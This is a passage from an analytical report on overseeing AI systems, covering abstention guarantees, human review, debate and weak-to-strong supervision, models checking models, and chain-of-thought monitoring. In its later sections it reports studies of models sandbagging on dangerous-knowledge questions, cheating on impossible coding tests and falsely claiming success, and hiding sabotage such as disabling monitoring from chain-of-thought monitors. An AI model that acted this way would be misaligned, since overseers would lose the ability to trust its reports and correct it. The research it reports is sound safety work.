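The second probability concerns the calibration set. If a developer repeated the procedure many times with fresh examples, at most a share δ of the resulting thresholds would miss the target. The error rate is an average over all accepted answers to questions from the same population as the calibration examples. The guarantee doesn't limit the chance of error on a single answer, a particular kind of question or the questions the system declines. It also treats all errors alike unless the developer specifies otherwise. Newer methods can control other losses, such as the false negative rate, as Doku (2026) notes in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*. They can therefore account for the severity of errors if someone can quantify it.

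Strict error targets require a lot of labelled data. If a system makes no errors on *n* calibration answers, the upper limit on its error rate at 95 percent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Certifying an error rate of 10 percent takes 29 error-free answers, and certifying 1 percent takes 299. A developer would need about 15,000 error-free answers to certify a rate of one in 5,000, the covered risk in the running example.

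A system can also meet its error target by answering almost no questions. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested small language models that choose from a list of options. On unfamiliar data, their full system never exceeded its 5 percent error target, but it answered none of the questions with one model and 1.4 percent with the other.

### Changed questions and confident errors

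The guarantee no longer holds when the mix of questions changes. Salem and colleagues set a threshold on science questions with an error budget of 10 percent. When the test questions had the same mix of difficulty as the calibration set, one model exceeded the budget in 11 percent of trials. When hard questions made up half the test instead of a third, it exceeded the budget in 47 percent. The researchers had used the model's own uncertainty to define which questions were hard, which exaggerated the effect, but the figure was still 31 percent when they used a different model to define difficulty. Setting a separate threshold for each level of difficulty almost eliminated the violations.

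Changing the prompt did more damage. When the researchers asked the same model to reason before answering but kept the old threshold, 20.3 percent of the accepted answers were wrong, twice the permitted error rate. Recalibrating the threshold for the new prompt cut this to 6.7 percent, but the model then answered only 36 percent of the questions instead of 67 percent.

Saeed and colleagues found a more basic failure when they asked models to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories and financial news into 20. Even the most confident 5 percent of the smallest model's answers were wrong 30 to 60 percent of the time, so no confidence threshold could have made it both useful and reliable. In another test, the researchers removed the correct option from the list so that every answer would be wrong, and their full system still answered about 60 percent of the questions. The models had only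 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. But the researchers point out that no guarantee of this kind is possible for a shift nobody has seen.

According to Doku, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate, on average, than all the answers above it. In Doku's tests, this condition nearly always held when a system was uncertain because it had little data, but it failed more often when circumstances had changed. For film ratings split by date, a confidence measure based on the number of past ratings broke the condition as often as refusing to answer at random did. A person may have many old ratings that are a poor guide to what they like now.

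Asking a model to check its own answer doesn't reliably expose confident errors. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) measured how often models were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, self-checking raised the figure from 56 to 89 percent. On questions built around common misconceptions, the figure rose only from 59 to 67 percent for Qwen, and for a DeepSeek model it fell from 61 to 49 percent, about the same as guessing. A model that answers wrongly because of a misconception may well repeat it when it checks.

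Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had the same problem when they replaced the outside grades in their record with the model's own. The method did worse than with no grades at all, because the model had misgraded the errors it was confident about. A separate AI judge, which agreed with the true grades 91 percent of the time, preserved most of the benefit.

### Groups that abstention leaves behind

Answering only when confident can raise a system's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy for some people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested image and text classifiers on five datasets in which a misleading cue usually went with the right answer. In one set of chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lung often had a chest tube to treat it. A model could learn to look for the tube and miss patients without one,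 who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

Letting the model decline to answer raised average accuracy on all five datasets. On a set of photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model declined more often, because the model was more often wrong about that group when it was more confident. On three others, including the X-rays, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On the fifth, the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the model answered only half the questions, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent in the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

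A small calculation shows how this happens. Each answer has a margin, equal to the model's confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. Suppose the margins in two groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, and the model gets 90 percent of the large group right but only 40 percent of the small group, which makes up 5 percent of cases. The system declines to answer whenever its confidence is less than one standard deviation.

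| | Accuracy, answering everything | Accuracy, with abstention | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 90% | 98% | 62% |
| Small group | 40% | 32% | 33% |
| Everyone | 87.5% | 96.4% | 61% |

In the small group, most of the confident answers are wrong. Withholding the less confident answers, which were closer to evenly split between right and wrong, lowers accuracy among the answers that remain. Someone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that abstention had worked very well.

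Jones and colleagues prove more generally that a group's accuracy before any abstention largely determines whether abstention helps it. They therefore trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, and abstention then improved accuracy in all of them. That training requires a group label for each example, which developers often don't have.

### Model judges that decline to judge

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers people would prefer. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, let such judges abstain. A cheap model judges first, a stronger one takes over if the first is not confident enough, and the system gives no verdict if no model is confident enough. The researchers estimate confidence by prompting each model to imitate several human annotators and measuring how much the imitations agree. They choose the confidence thresholds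 with a procedure close to Geifman and El-Yaniv's, so the guarantee covers average agreement with people on the cases the system judges.

On conversations with chatbots, the system judged 79.1 percent of the cases and agreed with people on more than 80 percent of those. GPT-4 on its own judged every case and agreed with people on about 78 percent. Comparing the two rates favors the new system because it skipped about a fifth of the cases. If its agreement on the cases it judged was exactly 80 percent, the worst-case bounds from the previous section give a range of 63 to 84 percent for its agreement across all cases.

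The researchers also checked whether the declined cases were the ones people disagree about. They collected three to five human verdicts on each case and measured the average share of people who sided with the majority. This share was 0.902 for the cases the system judged and 0.815 for those it declined, a clear statistical difference, so the declined cases were more contested on average. But annotators choosing at random would score about 0.7, so people still agreed about many of the declined cases. Some of those cases were hard for the system but were not matters of taste. If a company ranks chatbots using only the judged cases, its ranking will give too little weight to the questions on which people's preferences differ.

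### The people who receive the difficult cases

Simulations of selective prediction typically assume that whoever takes over a declined case decides as they would have without any AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 259 American clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Each clinician read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Three common causes of the condition can occur in any combination, and each has its own treatment. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, half the clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions. The other half saw a message that the model deferred to them in place of every wrong prediction, and occasionally in place of a correct one. The researchers could arrange this because they knew the true diagnoses.

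The table compares decisions for which the researchers had marked the AI's prediction as potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians withheld (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

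Clinicians who saw wrong predictions gave more unneeded treatments and missed more needed ones, a case of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Hiding those predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI but did not reduce missed treatments. With abstention, overall accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy without AI, but missed treatments rose significantly. Jabbour and colleagues add that failing to treat these patients may do more harm than treating them unnecessarily, a difference that overall accuracy does not measure.

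When the AI gave no answer, the clinicians may have taken this as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean that. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used AI at work and by 2 points among those who had, so experience with AI might help. But that comparison was exploratory, and the clinicians with AI experience were also older and more often physicians. The study was an online survey in which the cases without AI always came first, and clinicians on a ward might behave differently. Even so, a hospital that tested its clinicians without AI and assumed they would do equally well when an AI gave no answer could badly underestimate the number of missed treatments.

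### Counting both parts

Li calculated the accuracy of a system in which a small model handed over the fifth of questions it was least confident about to Gemma 4, a model about eight times its size with no special training for the task. The small model was 97.4 percent accurate on the questions it kept, but the combined system was 91.7 percent accurate, compared with 92.7 percent when the small model answered everything itself. Gemma got 76 of the 243 questions it received wrong, while the small model would have got 64 of them wrong. Li gives no margin of error for this comparison. Handing over only the least confident tenth raised accuracy slightly, to 93.4 percent. But when Li handed over 30 percent, choosing the questions by low confidence gave worse results than choosing them at random, because questions that were difficult for the small model were often difficult for Gemma too.

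A capable reviewer could turn the same selection into an advantage. The small model got 74 percent of its least confident fifth right, so any reviewer who does better than that on those questions improves the total. A reviewer who got 95 percent of them right would raise overall accuracy to 97 percent, which is higher than the model would score alone or the reviewer would score by answering everything at 95 percent. This would also use the reviewer's time efficiently, because that fifth contained 72 percent of the model's errors, about 3.6 times the share expected in a random fifth.

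Selective prediction used in this way reverses the first premise of the four-step argument, because people spend their time on the hard cases. Selection does no harm here if the person is competent and the developer measures both the system's accuracy on the questions it answers and people's performance after it declines. The first measurement can't replace the second, because the declined questions are not a random sample and none of the answered ones had low confidence. Quoting 97.4 percent as the system's overall accuracy is a mistake, because that figure covers only the four-fifths of questions on which the system was most confident.

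## Checking work that the supervisor could not have done

As described in the last section, people can improve a system's results by taking over the cases it declines, but only if they do better than the system on those cases. The supervisors of a very capable system may not do better, and may have to decide whether to rely on a program or proof they could not have produced themselves. If they can judge only routine work, and the most important work is seldom routine, verification will fail first on the most important decisions.

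### When checking is easier than doing

Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take a computer years, but multiplying two proposed factors to check them takes an instant. Similarly, a mathematician may spend a decade looking for a proof, but once somebody has written it in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step.

Passing tests is weaker evidence that a program is correct, because tests show only how the program behaves on the inputs somebody thought to try. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) asked language models to hide a fault in a program so that the program still passed its original tests but gave a wrong answer on an input the model had chosen. Checking a program can even be harder than writing a correct one. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and others in which models often failed to refute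 subtly wrong programs for problems they could solve correctly themselves.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a person can verify a claim through small checks, without following the whole argument. This depends on the chance that one check exposes a false claim, whatever the model answers. Suppose a model has multiplied two large tables of numbers. A person can test the result against a random list of zeros and ones instead of redoing the work, and a wrong result fails at least half the time. Five such tests let a wrong result through at most once in 32 times. But a person who carries out each test correctly 98 percent of the time has about a 10 percent chance of making a mistake in at least one of the five, and adding tests raises that chance.

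Small checks work much less well on a conference schedule that violates one of its 200 requirements. Someone who checks 50 requirements at random has only a 25 percent chance of finding the violation. The multiplication is easier to check because each test depends on the whole result, whereas checking the schedule reveals the violation only if the violated requirement is among those checked. A hidden fault in a long program is more like the violation in the schedule.

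Research judgement and long-term plans are even harder to check. It may take years to learn whether a laboratory chose the right problem, and nobody observes what would have happened if it had chosen another. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI spread first where people can verify outputs in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. They expect the cost of producing work to keep falling with the cost of computing, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time. Competition would then push companies to use agents for work they can't afford to check. This is an economic model, not a measurement, but it gives a reason to think the first premise of the four-step argument will become truer over time.

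However, some of an organisation's most important decisions can be among its best checked. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a blog post, points out that engineers can formally prove that a set of security policies is consistent, that a mission-critical algorithm is correct, or that a smart contract (a program that carries out a financial agreement) imposes no more than a certain liability. The post describes these problems as easier than formalising research mathematics, and their return on investment as easier to quantify.

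### Debate, consultancy and dividing up the work

Researchers have proposed several ways to help a supervisor judge work too difficult to check directly. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and a weaker judge questions it. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers. Researchers hope that each model will expose the other's errors, and that the judge will find it easier to recognise a flaw than to discover one. Other methods break a task into parts small enough for a person to judge, then combine the judgements. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two well-known versions, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling.

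All these methods can fail. A dishonest debater may hide a flaw in an argument so complicated that the opponent can't point to it, a problem known as obfuscated arguments. Theorists have found conditions under which debate stays reliable despite this problem. In one experiment that Zhang, Foster and Sedoc review, each judge saw only a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

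The same review reports that both human and AI judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate. In those experiments, though, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Real systems are usually right, which tempts a judge to defer to them. Recchia and colleagues therefore tested people who knew that the model was usually but not always correct.

In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, with two options per question. They could question GPT-3.5, which answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants got 55 percent right before talking to the model and 71 percent afterwards. They would have scored 75 percent if they had accepted all its answers.

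Participants did much worse than average when the model was wrong. They ended up with the right answer on 72 of those 192 questions (38 percent), and in 20 of those 72 cases the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. The overall result implies that participants were right about 82 percent of the time on the questions that the model got right.

Half the participants had also read arguments from the model for both answers. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis they did better when the model was wrong. A method like that could be worth using even if it leaves average accuracy unchanged, provided the errors it catches are severe.

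The second study gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with GPT-4's answer and argument in front of them and about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. The guided group got 73 percent right and the other group 74 percent, while GPT-4's answers were 75 percent correct. After doing the research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong, and a bonus of $15 per correct answer did not prevent this. Ten people who worked without any AI also scored 73 percent, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, though ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion. A company with a review process like this could truthfully report that a person had spent 20 minutes on every decision,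 even if the reviews did not make the decisions more accurate.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment with more encouraging results, in which people working with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. This suggests that many succeeded by answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest, a strategy that stops helping once the model can answer everything they can.

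### As the gap in ability grows

Engels and colleagues studied what happens to oversight when the system becomes stronger than its overseer. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it, and rated both sides on the Elo scale used in chess. A player 400 points behind an opponent can expect to score about 9 percent. For each game, the researchers fitted lines relating a model's skill in each role to its general ability, as measured by a public chatbot ranking. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability.

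| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out in discussion which of six players is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the rest only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimates also allow for intermediate models, where a trusted model vets a slightly stronger one, which then vets the next. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of three steps that each succeed 80 percent of the time succeeds only 51 percent of the time.

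These percentages come from the fitted lines, and overseers did better than that in some of the actual games. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers succeeded barely more than 50 percent of the time against the weakest overseers. More capable models produced working faults more often but hid them no better. The researchers also prompted the models to play the adversary, which may be a poor guide to how a system with its own aims would behave.

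In the debate game, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. Recchia and colleagues object that the questions stayed equally difficult, so the better judges may have known more of the answers. The same objection limits what the experiment can show about selection. The experiment suggests that oversight weakens as a system's abilities outgrow its overseer's, but it does not show which decisions the overseer gets wrong first. On some tasks, a gap in ability may never matter. Engels and colleagues note that two players who have mastered noughts and crosses always draw, however intelligent one of them is.

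### Overseers that share the system's mistakes

Companies increasingly ask one model to check another, which makes it cheap to check every answer. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, and the model that checks it would also get 10 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong on about one question. If half their mistakes coincide, they will both be wrong on five. The checker reads every answer and is equally accurate in both cases, but five times as many errors may get past it in the second.

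*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, after subtracting the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Nine models judged the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged. One large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41 percent right and the Llama model 51 percent.

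In a study of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, AI checkers will become less independent just as people come to rely on them more. But the similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions, so the study gives little reason to think that a checker's blind spots are concentrated there. Models still share more mistakes in total on hard questions, because they get more of them wrong.

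Checkers that differ from the system can be useful even if they are no better at the task. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (March 2026), Gorbett and Jana had a second model read the first model's answer and measured how low a probability it assigned to the words. On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, this measure scored 0.73 at telling wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is guessing, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.59. For one pair of same-sized models from different developers, the scores were 0.90 and 0.50 respectively. The size of the second model's accuracy advantage made no clear difference on these questions.

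The method performed worse on multi-step arithmetic problems. When a model that solved 90 percent of them checked one that solved 37 percent, the score was only 0.65. It is more reliable for the second model to work out its own answer, but this takes ten to a hundred times as much computation. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. If larger models share more mistakes, disagreement between them will be less informative.

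### Learning from easy cases

Supervisors may not need to judge hard cases if a model can learn to handle them from easy ones. Two studies made this plausible in 2024. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Peter Hase and colleagues) found that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Zhiqing Sun and colleagues trained a model to grade solutions to easier mathematics problems, then used it to improve solutions to harder ones. This is the main reply to the second premise. If good behaviour carries over from easy cases to hard ones, decisions that are too hard for anyone to check need not be especially likely to go wrong.

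Later work on a related method, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's imperfect answers, is also fairly encouraging. Goel and colleagues tested it with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The strong models averaged 75.1 percent accuracy at first, and their weak supervisors, which had already trained on the tasks, averaged 79.2 percent. After learning from the supervisors' answers, the strong models reached 82.5 percent, so they did not simply copy their supervisors' mistakes. That was about two-thirds of the way to the 86.3 percent they reached with correct answers. The gains were larger when the two models' mistakes differed more.

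Some methods carry over less well. With the confidence thresholds that Salem and colleagues tested, for example, the error rate exceeded the promised limit far more often when the questions became harder.

The more basic difficulty is knowing whether good behaviour has carried over to harder tasks. Hase, Sun and their colleagues could tell because their hard questions had known answers. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers designing an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest, a task with no known answer. A developer might train a model on the easier task of predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it learns what makes models honest. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the model may learn only to predict their results, and nobody could grade its new experiments well enough to find out.

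### Work with no agreed standard of correctness

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, examine plans to have AI agents do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a bus in a photograph, even though nobody can define exactly what one looks like. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is also systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research is full of them.

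Researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to test something else, such as its honesty in an artificial setting, and then judge how well the result predicts the behaviour they care about. Physicists made a comparable misjudgement when they accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, and later experiments corrected them. But an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

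Training may also change which errors remain. Suppose agents make 100 kinds of error and reviewers notice 80 of them. If training on the reviewers' approval eliminates exactly those 80, the agents are much better, but the reviewers notice none of the 20 that remain. Reported errors would fall to zero, which would look like complete success. Bowkis and colleagues fear that further training would make errors even harder to notice, and that agents' mistakes may not resemble the human ones that reviewers have learned to look for.

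Even correct findings can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten experiments would each miss a dangerous model 20 percent of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5 percent chance that the theory is wrong in a way that would make all ten miss the model, the chance is at least 5 percent. Breaking the assessment into parts doesn't remove this problem, because someone still has to judge how the parts depend on each other. Splitting it up helps only if each part is easier to judge than the whole, which Bowkis and colleagues regard as an open question for alignment research.

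This is the clearest case for the second premise, because nobody can safely try out the final decision, which makes the work hard to check and its errors dangerous. It is still an argument about what could happen, with no estimate of how often it does. The paper's figures on current systems come from coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. Researchers could count these failures because they already knew that no honest solution existed.

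Nearly all the evidence on oversight also depends on having known answers. Recchia and colleagues had experts verify the answers to their legal and medical questions, and the studies of shared mistakes and of disagreement between models used benchmarks with answer keys. Where there was no key, as in the simulated crisis, the researchers had another model declare the winner. The experiments are therefore a selected sample of the work people want to oversee, and they leave out almost everything that has no agreed answer. Reweighting the sample can't fix this, just as data on other defendants can't show what people arrested for murder would do if released.

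Bowkis and colleagues suggest two partial substitutes. Researchers can give non-experts work that only experts can judge, and have experts grade the result. They can also use research problems that scientists solved after a model's training data ends. Both still require that somebody eventually found the answer. The resulting bias may sometimes make oversight look less effective than it is. People in the first study by Recchia and colleagues spent a median of about seven minutes on each question in fields they did not know, while a real reviewer may have years of training and colleagues to ask.

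### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

Machine checking works best in mathematics, and even there it reaches only part of what AI produces. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI described attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By August the company had published ten more results, on problems whose main result had not advanced for at least a decade. Each came with a formal proof that a machine can recheck, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

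The next release, on 6 October 2026, was much larger. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the release covered about 9 percent of them. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) puts the share of papers with computer-checkable proof code at about 45 percent, which leaves roughly 400 without it. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index to part of the release, quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

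The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of these accounts establishes whether the three had proof code. The faulty argument probably had none, since a proof checker would normally catch a wrong sign. This is a guess, because code may cover only part of a paper or prove a formal statement that differs from the one in the text.

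If none of the three had code, the known error rate among papers without code is about 0.8 percent. That figure includes only the errors found in the first day, and nobody could have read 400 research papers closely in that time. It also depends on whether we count papers or mistakes, because one mistake invalidated three papers.

These accounts also don't establish whether the formalised results were the easier ones. The ten results from August show that old, difficult problems can yield formal proofs. How hard a proof is to formalise also depends on whether mathematicians have already written the necessary definitions in Lean, which has more to do with the branch of mathematics than with how hard the theorem was to prove. But an attempt to formalise a proof may fail because the proof has a gap, in which case papers without code would be more likely to be wrong. The 45 percent figure also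 gives every paper equal weight, whether it settles the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about what computers can efficiently approximate, or slightly reduces the running time of a known algorithm.

OpenAI could help settle the matter by disclosing which papers it tried and failed to formalise, and why. Outsiders could also pick 40 of the remaining papers at random and formalise them, or have experts check them line by line. If all 40 were sound, the error rate among the papers without code would probably be below about 7 percent. The work may get easier, since *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, reported in November 2026 that AI's growing ability to formalise proofs by itself is changing the field.

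## Whether harder tasks hide or expose a model's reasoning

When a supervisor can't judge a model's answer, reading its reasoning may still show whether something went wrong. There is good reason to expect written reasoning to be more informative on hard tasks than on easy ones, the opposite of what the four-step argument would imply. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, a single run through its network called a forward pass. When a problem takes more steps than one pass allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. On an easy question, the model can compute the answer before writing anything, and its chain of thought may only justify an answer it already has.

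Scott Emmons and colleagues built on this distinction in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They argued that the earlier experiments in which models omitted what had influenced them used tasks that did not require written reasoning. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues wrote in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) that monitoring was perfect or nearly perfect in the few earlier experiments where the reasoning was demonstrably necessary.

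If harder tasks generally forced models to write out their reasoning, selection would help the overseer. An agent planning an elaborate theft would have to write out the plan, so a monitor that reads chains of thought would be most informative about the most ambitious misbehaviour.

### What a model can do without writing

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Melody Guan and colleagues developed three kinds of test for monitors. In the first, the researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor must judge whether the change influenced the answer. In the second, the monitor must identify steps the model took, such as which theorem it used. In the third, it must judge whether the output has some property, such as cheating on a programming test. Monitors generally did better when the chains of thought were longer, and monitors that could read the chains of thought did much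 better than those that saw only actions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the same pattern for a model released in September 2026. But OpenAI varied the length of the reasoning by changing the model's effort on the same tasks. The result shows that longer reasoning helps the monitor, but not that harder tasks expose more of a model's reasoning.

OpenAI's sabotage tests come closer to varying the difficulty. Astra had to complete a real coding task in a replica of the company's systems while secretly doing something harmful, such as disabling monitoring. In one version it received step-by-step instructions for the sabotage, and in the other it had to work out the steps itself. Astra was much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at evading monitors that read only the chain of thought, especially when it had instructions and when it used little reasoning effort. The sabotage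 was easier to hide when the model had less to work out. When a sensitive monitor could also see the model's actions, evasion was close to zero.

In another test, OpenAI asked Astra to solve a hidden mathematics problem while writing software and to conceal the answer in its code. The company chose problems that took the model between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions always detected this. However, the monitor was set up to look for irrelevant mathematics, and a real overseer would rarely know exactly what to look for.

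The set of tasks that require written reasoning also shrinks as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute measured how much working time a competition mathematics problem could require before a model answering without written reasoning failed more than half the time. The limit was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. The institute cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. If the figure is roughly right, many tasks that used to expose a model's reasoning no longer do.

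Astra's chains of thought were less useful to monitors than Sol's, mostly because they were shorter and sometimes empty. When OpenAI compared long chains of thought of equal length, the gap largely closed in three tests but remained in two others. In one of those two, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but the rationale in its chain of thought appeared to be independent of that opinion.

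Astra is also better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Researchers told models how to write their reasoning, such as by avoiding certain words or alternating capital and lowercase letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time and Sol 16.1 percent. When asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else, Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered correctly. That question only required recalling a fact. Control weakens as the reasoning gets longer, which again suggests that difficulty exposes reasoning.

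However, a dangerous act can be easy. OpenAI told both models to deliberately do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught Sol nearly every time, but Astra on fewer than 11 percent of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong. Choosing a wrong answer takes almost no reasoning, yet a model that did so without being told to could lead its developer to believe it was too weak to be dangerous.

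### Hints on hard questions

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) seems to contradict the claim that difficulty exposes reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models questions that included hints about the answers, then checked whether models that used a hint acknowledged it in their chains of thought. The models did so less often on harder questions.

Separating the difficulty of the question from the difficulty of using the hint resolves most of the conflict. A model may need pages of reasoning to solve a hard science problem but none to copy the answer from a hint. In tests by Bürger and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did not need written reasoning to give the hinted answer, although two other small models sometimes did.

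Chen's result still matters for oversight, because a shortcut helps a model most on questions it can't solve without one. Someone who sees several pages of reasoning about a hard question may assume that the reasoning produced the answer when the hint did.

### How much thought the harm requires

Bürger and colleagues replace the division between necessary and unnecessary reasoning with four levels, based on how the reasoning relates to what the monitor is trying to detect. The examples here are adapted from their account of a model that cheats on a programming task.

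| Level | What the written reasoning is needed for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The task is simple, and so is the cheat of writing the expected test results into the program |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model must reason at length to find that it can't solve the task, but the cheat takes no further thought |
| 2 | Processing the thing the monitor is looking for | The possibility of cheating influences the reasoning throughout, but no part of it is mainly about cheating |
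| 3.*m* | At least *m* forward passes in a row devoted mainly to that thing | The cheat is so complex that the model has to plan it |

To measure monitorability, the researchers run a model many times on the same case, with a particular fact in the prompt and without it. Let *p*₁ be the share of answers that are correct with the fact, and *p*₀ the share that are correct without it. If the fact helps, the smallest share of correct answers that it must have influenced is:

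*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁

They also measure *a*, the share of correct answers whose chain of thought uses the fact as a reason rather than just repeating it from the prompt. The monitorability score is the smaller of 1 and *a*/*R*.

Suppose a model diagnoses a patient 1,000 times and is right 600 times. After researchers delete the patient's sex from the prompt, it is right 450 times. The patient's sex must therefore have influenced at least 150 of the 600 correct answers, so *R* is 0.25. If sex appears as a reason in the chain of thought for 30 of the 600, *a* is 0.05 and the score is 0.2, which means the chain of thought mentions the influence at most a fifth as often as it should.

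A low score is more informative than a high one, because *R* is only a minimum. Suppose a model is always right when it sees a certain laboratory value and right half the time when it doesn't. *R* is then 0.5, even if the model relied on the value every time it saw it. The model could therefore earn a perfect score by mentioning the value in only half of those answers.

The mentions may also appear in answers that the researchers' change did not affect. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a model might have given the same answer without the change, so a better score on such tests does not necessarily mean better detection of what the change caused. In the invented case, 150 mentions would give a perfect score even if they all appeared in answers that the model would have got right anyway. A model that called every fact influential would also get a perfect score.

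Bürger and colleagues applied the score to real patient records. Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about each patient. For Level 1, they kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1 percent chance of diagnosing the patient correctly without written reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers, and whether the record noted a query about the patient's use of the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24 percent. The chains of thought almost never gave either fact as a reason, and the score for each was close to zero.

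For those percentages, the researchers counted only patients for whom the fact raised the rate of correct diagnosis by more than eight percentage points. A smaller effect would have been hard to measure and might have meant that the fact only tipped a close decision. The low scores therefore come from cases where the fact had a fairly strong influence, which is where one would most expect the reasoning to mention it.

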